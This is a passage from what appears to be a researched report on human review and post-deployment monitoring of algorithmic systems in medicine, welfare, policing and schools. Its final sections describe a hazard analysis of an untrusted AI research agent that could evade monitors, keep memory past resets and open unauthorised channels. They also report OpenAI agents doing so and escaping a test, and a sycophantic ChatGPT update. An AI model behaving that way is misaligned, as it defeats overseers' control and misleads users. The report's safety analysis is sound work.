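| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct after a wrong suggestion |
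|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. The drop could be smaller in a real clinic, where radiologists may be more careful because patients' health depends on their ratings. It could also be larger, because real products make wrong suggestions far less often and so give radiologists fewer chances to become suspicious.

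A model can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Training doesn't reliably keep reviewers from being misled by a system's mistakes. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped.

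The largest trial that Sánchez covers is much more encouraging. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. However, the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

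In a smaller trial that also tested the model alone, fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, so the result depends partly on how doctors use the model.

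### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who rarely works without a model may gradually become worse at spotting its errors. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Nineteen experienced doctors still performed some examinations without it. According to Sánchez, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

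The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients might explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

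| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant loss of skill in either group, and no lasting improvement. But for the experienced doctors, the results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

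Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven. The Polish and Norwegian studies followed doctors for a few years at most, and all of them had worked without AI before. A benefits office that hires new caseworkers after introducing a model would eventually have only reviewers who had never done the job without one.

### What policies expect of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it, and consider other information.

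Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption that people are good at catching a system's mistakes. American judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants, and often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. An override may be correct, since a judge may know something that the score omits, but that possibility is a weak defence if judges use their discretion mainly against one group.

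Green also objects that human oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation, not the software. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If detectives rejected 90% of its false matches and accepted every true one, they would still be pursuing an innocent person in about 70% of the matches they accepted.

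Green proposes that agencies be required to justify their use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that their reviewers can do what is expected of them, and to obtain public approval before using it. He does not want to replace reviewers with unsupervised algorithms. Much of his evidence comes from experiments with non-experts. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are an important exception, because they overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

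### What explanations can fix

Developers often try to help reviewers by explaining the model's output, for example by listing the features that raised a person's score or describing what would have to change for the model to produce a different result.

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer, Dobbe and colleagues (2026) examined a model that Rotterdam used until 2021 to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They used STPA to identify five hazards, then considered whether even very good explanations could have reduced them.

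| Hazard | What could go wrong | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model relies on subjective or unsuitable information about people | Prompt staff to question the data, but not decide which data are acceptable |
| Misread output | Staff cannot tell why the model selected someone, so they cannot object | Reveal some of the reasons |
| Secrecy | Recipients do not know that a model selected them | Nothing until the city tells them |
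| Late complaints | People who depend on benefits are reluctant to complain, or do not know what to contest | Suggest what they could change or challenge |
| Repeated investigations | The model keeps selecting someone whom investigators have already cleared | Nothing unless the city changes how it selects people |

Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five hazards, misread output and late complaints. Even for these, the model's size was an obstacle. It used 315 features, which form 49,455 pairs, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 100 working days. The researchers also generated explanations of what a person would have to change to get a different result, and some of these involved up to 70 features.

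The researchers worked from documents and did not test explanations on Rotterdam's staff. Their argument about secrecy and repeated investigations doesn't depend on such a test, because those hazards arise from the city's procedures rather than from anyone's failure to understand the model. The count of two out of five does not measure how much harm each hazard caused.

Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers have produced mixed results. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people improved more when the AI's output came with an explanation. The form of the explanation may account for some of the difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who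 saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were only 2.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

Radiologists who saw the list were also more likely to adopt GPT-4's errors. When its first choice was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. However, some of this benefit came from better advice rather than better review, because GPT-4 was more often right when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where its advice was equally good in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

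### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

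The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian. When it determined that a crash was imminent, Uber's design kept it from braking hard and relied on the driver to act. Uber had also switched off the car's original collision warning and emergency braking. The car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, its manufacturer, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The driver had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

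The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors later charged the driver. A critic at Visual Expert, a website on human factors, found the investigators' choice of probable cause surprising, given their criticism of the company. The investigators had also called such distraction a typical effect of automation.

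The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had removed other safeguards, and the last one depended on a person staying alert while the car usually drove itself. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported that the board's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". A caseworker who must approve hundreds of scores a day similarly has the formal power to stop an error but little chance of noticing it.

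### When review does help

Review works better when the reviewer has enough time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-generated labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Many organisations create this problem by requiring a written justification for every override but none for an approval. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove the incentive to agree.

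Reviewers also need information that the model lacks. Someone who sees only the model's inputs and score has to judge the same data better than the model did, which is hard if the model is better at the task. A caseworker who can phone the claimant, for example, may learn that a suspicious payment was a loan from a relative. Green also cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

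Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, because they may notice a mistake and still let it through. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. An employer that wants reviewers to prevent discrimination has to tell them that doing so takes priority over hiring targets, and must not punish them for the resulting delays.

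Finally, reviewers need to learn whether their decisions were right, because experience with a model is not enough to teach them when to reject its advice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked.

No experiment has tested all four conditions together in a public service, so their combined effect is unknown. Meeting these conditions also costs money. If a review takes 20 minutes instead of two, an office needs ten times as many reviewers or has to review a tenth as many cases.

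### How to measure a reviewer

Many organisations can easily count how often reviewers overrule a model, but this count is of little use in judging whether they catch its mistakes. The table uses the earlier example of a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Reviewer | Outputs overturned | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and makes none | 5% | 0% |
| Overturns one output in 20 at random | 5% | 9.5% |
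| Approves everything | 0% | 5% |

The best and worst reviewers here have the same override rate. The deployer can tell them apart only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It could collect blind second decisions on a random sample of cases, like those suggested for inspectors, and use them to calculate *c* and *w* overall and for different groups of people.

The sample has to be fairly large because errors are rare. Among 1,000 decisions, the model would make about 50 mistakes. If the reviewer corrected 25 of them, the true share of mistakes the reviewer corrects could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. The deployer can get a more precise figure by adding known errors to the reviewer's queue, as long as it stops them before they affect anyone. If the reviewer corrected half of 200 such errors, the range would narrow to 43% to 57%. Too many at once would make reviewers unusually suspicious, so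 the deployer should spread them over several months.

It should also record how long each review takes and have reviewers decide some cases without the model. Sánchez proposes such tests to detect a loss of skill, though nobody has yet established how well they work. They would also show whether the reviewers or the model do better alone.

If the results are poor, the deployer can change which cases people review. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 benefit claims are unusual and contain 60 of the model's 100 errors. The reviewer from the first example, who made the error rate worse by checking everything, now checks only these 200. The reviewer corrects 30 errors and adds 7, so the overall error rate falls from 5% to 3.85%. The 40 errors in the other claims would go through without review, and the people affected would need another way to get them corrected.

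## Whether harm is noticed after deployment

Errors that reviewers miss can still be found later if someone looks for them. Most organisations look by monitoring the model. They compare its inputs with the training data, as the stability index does, or its predictions with actual outcomes. Comparing predictions with outcomes is limited because the model may have influenced the outcomes, and the organisation sees only those it records.

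### Predictions that change the outcome

If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that affect the outcome they predict "performative" and describes them mathematically.

Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. When predictions are performative, the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once an organisation uses that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on those cases:

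PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the error on that case, and E means the average. The settings θ appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and helps produce the outcomes.

The "best" model can then mean either a stable model or an optimal one. A stable model is best for the data it has produced, so retraining on those data gives the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models, each judged on the data it would produce.

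A simplified example of a bank, based on a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, shows the difference. Half the bank's customers are risky and half are safe. Without a model, 70% of risky customers and 30% of safe ones would miss a payment. The bank uses a model to predict each customer's chance of missing a payment, then raises the interest rate for customers above 50% and lowers it for those below. For each percentage point the prediction is above or below 50%, the customer's true chance of missing a payment rises or falls by 0.2 points.

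| Model | Prediction for risky customers | Risky customers who miss a payment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before deployment | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The first model's prediction is four points too low, so the bank retrains it. The next version predicts 74%, the one after that predicts 74.8%, and later predictions settle at 75%. A monitoring report would now show no problem, because predictions match outcomes exactly. But the share of risky customers who miss a payment is five points higher than it would be without the model.

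The optimal model is even worse for risky customers. It makes outcomes more extreme, and extreme outcomes are easier to predict, so its error is lower. Safe customers pay less interest and miss fewer payments, so the bank's total number of missed payments stays the same, and neither the error nor this total would alert the bank to the harm.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends the point beyond such simple cases. It shows how to find models that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from true outcomes, meaning roughly that no practical test can distinguish them.

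A model that prevents harm can look worse than it is. Suppose a hospital model raises 1,000 alerts, and 200 of those patients would deteriorate without help. If staff respond and protect 100 of the 200, the share of alerts that appear correct falls from 20% to 10%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that hospitals could abandon effective models for this reason. In their simulations, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65% when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points.

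Measured accuracy can therefore stay high while a model does harm, and fall because it does good.

### Patrols that follow their own records

In predictive policing, each forecast depends on records that earlier patrols produced. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove that this can make a very small difference between two districts grow without limit. In one of their examples, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. If the police sent patrols in proportion to crime, B would get 52% of them. But if they allocate patrols by the crimes that earlier patrols found, they eventually send every patrol to B.

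The table shows a simplified version in which the police divide 1,000 patrols each month according to the crimes found the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |

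By the end of the second year, B appears from the records to have ten times as much crime as A. The total number of crimes found each month has risen from 105 to 109, so a police chief who judged the model by that figure would think it was working.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of actual drug use. Based on those estimates, 57% of patrols should have gone to the busier of two districts, but the simulated police ended up sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced this distortion but did not eliminate it.

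The proposed remedy is to discard more of the crimes found in heavily patrolled districts. In month 12, B gets 74% of the patrols, so the police would discard 74% of the crimes found there and 26% of those found in A. That would leave about 21 crimes in B and 19 in A, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10.

The remedy changes the data before they reach the model, so it is compatible with Dobbe's argument that no correction inside the model can prevent the loop. But it assumes that patrols find crime at the rate it occurs. If officers stop and search people more readily in B, the filtered data will still exaggerate B's crime. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, so it shows that the loop can occur but not how strong it is in any real police force.

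### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals provide better field evidence. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the health software company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported the model's performance in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

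According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. But a low threshold should also reduce missed cases, and the model still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company's definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to patients.

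In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then used data from 77,582 stays at the same hospital to examine when the model made its correct predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
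| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Less information is also available early on, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Whatever the cause, the model was no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful.

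An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. This is compatible with the Michigan results, because an alert could help a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis by making staff act faster, and an AUC does not measure that effect.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the revised model flagged did not develop sepsis.

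The threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases varied widely. It was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

The model may also have influenced the outcome used to test it. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and a doubtful alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think the risk was limited because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, and because the hospitals already used alerts from the old one. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

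Monitoring eventually exposed the original model's weakness, but the knowledge spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the model.

### How many hospitals check

Many hospitals lack the data and skills that the Michigan researchers had to test a commercial model. According to Healthcare Dive, a study in Health Affairs found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to have done so.

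A national survey shows that checks became more thorough in 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models. The percentages in the table cover only hospitals that used these models.

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, for at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, for at least some models | 73% | 74% |
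| Monitoring after introduction, for all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after introduction, for at least some models | Not asked | 79% |

These figures may be too favourable. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and those that take an interest in their models may have been more willing to answer. The figures also do not separate hospitals that track patient outcomes from those that occasionally look at a chart of alert volumes.

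Other sources are more pessimistic. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools after deployment, even though a change in laboratory equipment or patient population can make them less accurate. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the Food and Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after deployment. Hospitals may therefore have to design their own checks, which is hardest for small independent hospitals.

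### Accurate warnings and uncertain benefit

A hospital could measure its model's accuracy perfectly and still not know whether the model helps anyone. The clearest evidence of this gap comes from Wisconsin's school dropout warnings. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a risk score for each pupil in the middle grades, based on more than 40 features such as test results and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system.

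The scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

But a warning is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. If a high-risk label leads a school to help a student, the student should become more likely to graduate. To test this, the researchers compared students just above and below the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students were nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label.

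The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points compared with a moderate-risk label, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a great deal, done nothing or done slight harm. Although the researchers had outcomes for about 215,000 students, only 1,888 were close enough to the cut-off for this comparison. They would have needed roughly four times as many for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off, so it doesn't measure the effect of the whole system.

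*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. If the label had no effect, nobody can tell whether schools ignored it or tried to help and failed.

The evaluation also found a disparity that the overall AUC does not show. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for White students and about 60% for non-White students. A school that started with the students with the lowest predicted chances would have helped White students first, even though both groups needed help equally.

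Individual scores may not have been necessary. Information about schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that a warning system based on whole schools or districts would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The researchers caution that this may not hold in places less segregated than Wisconsin or with a very different geography. Still, someone who monitored only the scores' accuracy would not have asked whether funding those five schools would do more good.

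### Errors that leave the organisation

Errors that begin in one organisation and cause harm in another are harder to trace than those in Wisconsin, where schools could look up what became of their own students. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States about "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes a chain of further problems. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one. The consequences often appeared late and far from their source, much as changes by other departments could disrupt the Dutch banks' models. Because the practitioners were describing their own projects, their accounts indicate that cascades are common but not how often they harm the people models make decisions about.

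Harm can also build up across organisations that never exchange data. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and each employer's hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the models make unrelated mistakes, all three will reject about one person. If the employers use the same model and see the same information, all three will reject the same 100 people. Each employer's monitoring would show a 10% error rate in both cases, so none of them could discover that some people were rejected by all three.

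*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) looked for this pattern by comparing how different deployed models performed on the same cases. It found evidence in several settings that models tend to succeed or fail on the same cases, and that improving the models mostly did not change this. The difficulty of some cases explains only part of the pattern. Developers may also be using the same training data or components, in which case switching to a different supplier might not help someone who was rejected.

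An outside body would have to link decisions from several organisations to find such people. Linking is technically simple if the organisations use the same identifier for each person, but it creates a sensitive database of everyone's rejections. Researchers could reduce this risk by submitting the same test applications to several models instead of collecting real applicants' records.

### Monitoring outcomes

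Supporters of monitoring can reply that an organisation can track outcomes as well as accuracy, for example by counting deaths, graduations or wrongful accusations. The Swedish breast-screening trial counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The 2026 sepsis study is a partial example from routine care. The hospitals calculated the old model's scores in the background after switching to the new one, and the researchers compared sepsis rates with those from earlier years.

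The reply is sound, but outcomes alone are hard to interpret. As Ansari and colleagues explain, an unchanged death rate could mean that the model is inaccurate, that staff don't trust it, or that no effective treatment exists. A falling death rate could reflect the season or another change in care.

The organisation therefore needs a comparison group. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original theory of performative prediction leaves out the case in which nobody deploys a model. One can use the theory to compare deployed models with each other, but not to define the effect of deploying a model rather than none.

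Hospitals can create a comparison group by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen cases. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger patients once staff rely on the model. The objection is much weaker before the model becomes routine, when nobody knows whether it helps. After that, withholding the output may no longer be possible. The hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study could not test both models silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. Such hospitals can still compare patients on either side of the alert threshold, as the researchers did in Wisconsin, or introduce a new version ward by ward in random order.

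Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical alternative that does not require withholding anything. It estimates how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and corrects the model's measured accuracy to account for them. The method worked in simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. That estimate will be wrong if doctors treat the sickest patients first and the records do not fully capture how sick they are.

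Comparison groups also have to be large. If a model reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 10% to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 of these patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. The four health systems in the 2026 study recorded 7,401 sepsis cases in total. A single hospital can test whether its model is accurate, but it usually has too few patients to establish whether the model saves lives. Hospitals would have to pool their results, which a developer or regulator could organise more easily than a single hospital could.

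Follow-up data may take years to arrive. In Wisconsin, a student scored in eighth grade would not normally graduate until more than four years later, so faulty scores could affect several more year groups before anyone saw the results. Schools could have recorded earlier signs, such as whether a flagged student received tutoring and then missed fewer classes. In a randomised trial with 73 schools, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. Such early measures can show that a system is not working, but they can't establish that more students will graduate.

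Even a large study with good follow-up can miss a rare but serious harm, so people also need a way to report what happened to them. Complaints and incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, including those that appear in another organisation, but they are poor evidence of how common a harm is. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, found that some sources of information on devices already in use have underreporting, late warnings and missing denominators (the number of people who used the device). If one office receives 20 complaints about 100,000 decisions and another receives 5 about 5,000, the second has a complaint rate five times as high, but the first would look worse if the number of decisions were unknown.

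Someone also has to look for common causes across the reports and tell the developer and other organisations that use the same model or data what they find. If three benefit claimants complain about the same wrong income figure, the office should correct their files and also find everyone else whose decision relied on that data source, whether or not they complained.

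## Whether the practices carry over to general-purpose models and agents

The Dutch banks used models built for a single task. Developers release general-purpose models, such as the language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, for many uses, and hospitals, schools and benefits offices decide what to do with them. Developers also turn these models into agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. Dobbe and Wolters, who did their interviews before such systems became widespread, expected their findings to "largely apply" to newer AI. Two failures at OpenAI suggest that they were mostly right, although some of the gaps appeared in new places.

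### A model without a defined use

Dobbe argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe by working on the model alone. A team can write a safety constraint only if it knows how people will use the system. For example, a benefits office can forbid caseworkers to reject a claim based only on an AI summary. The model's developer cannot set this rule because it does not know that the office uses the model. The developer can measure how often the model gives a wrong answer, but this measures reliability, which Leveson distinguishes from safety.

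Dobbe draws on the "curse of flexibility", an idea from Leveson's work on software. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and fix the resulting problems with more software, until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, since even its developers understand little of what happens inside a large model. Other companies then build products on these models, which further separates the programmers from the people who know the work. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and suggests that many safety-critical tasks call for simpler models or no AI at all.

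This argument is convincing against claims that a model is safe for every use, but less so against claims about a particular use, which a deployer can define. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model only to turn finished decisions into plain-language letters, and a caseworker checks the amount and the deadline before sending each one. The office can analyse this system for hazards much as a bank could analyse its alert filter. But if the caseworker can also open a chat window and ask whether a claimant seems dishonest, the analysis no longer covers all the ways the office can use the model. Unplanned uses were a fairly small concern at the banks, but they are among the first things a deployer of a general-purpose model has to control.

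### The laboratories' case

The companies that train the most capable models have a reason to concentrate on the model, because some hazards come with it wherever people use it. A model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon would be dangerous in a school or a bank, and neither could do much about it. The companies' safety frameworks therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must have particular safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also describes how Anthropic reviews a model before the company's own staff start using it, and monitors that use afterwards.

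OpenAI describes similar layers for ChatGPT. Before releasing an update, it runs the model on large sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and tests its answers on topics such as suicide. For the most advanced models, it also checks for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks, and asks people inside and outside the company to try to make the model misbehave. A small number of users then get the update before everyone else.

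These controls are part of disciplined model engineering, and the laboratories have far more money for them than Bank B had. The laboratories can also correct a fault centrally. OpenAI once replaced a bad version of ChatGPT for all its users in about a day, whereas Bank A's analysts were still working with a faulty model when Dobbe and Wolters interviewed them.

However, capability thresholds are designed for catastrophes. A model could stay below every threshold and still leave a medical condition out of its summary of a benefit claim. If it did so in 1% of 50,000 files, caseworkers would decide 500 claims without that information. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that the expertise to prevent such harm often lies outside the companies that develop the models. Kroll and colleagues make the harsher criticism that much work on AI safety shifts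 responsibility onto front-line developers and consumers. The first International AI Safety Report (2025) supports part of this criticism. According to Dobbe, it found that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

The controls can also fail at what the laboratories designed them to do. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, and Anthropic revised its assessment of them after discovering it. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

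### A hazard analysis of an AI agent

Dobbe proposes system safety as an alternative. Mylius tested whether System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could work inside a laboratory. When Mylius wrote in 2025, the leading companies' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe in detail any structured method for finding hazards.

Mylius analysed a hypothetical AI company whose researchers use an agent that they do not fully trust. The agent can write code, run experiments and browse the web, and it might send the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius drew a control structure that included the agent, the researcher, the models that monitor the agent, a human auditor, and a team that can shut everything down. The four STPA prompts then produced many ways in which an action could be unsafe. Mylius examined four of them in more detail:

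- The team shuts the agent down too late.
- A reset fails to clear the agent's memory.
- The human auditor approves malicious work.
- The agent stores information in files, where it survives a reset.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests. No second team analysed the same company with another method, so the study cannot show how many of these causes an ordinary workshop would have found.

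The analysis started from a list of 18 hazards, including the agent creating unauthorised communication channels. Ten months later, agents at OpenAI did so, and staff were slow to stop them. STPA deserves only limited credit for anticipating this, because Mylius took the hazards from a threat model that the analysis assumed already existed. Mylius also left tests before deployment out of scope, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test.

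The analysis also covered only six losses, all of them to the AI company, including stolen secrets, lost money and a damaged reputation. Mylius notes that a full analysis could add other people's losses. Without them, a company could overlook harm to outsiders, as Bank A might have done.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

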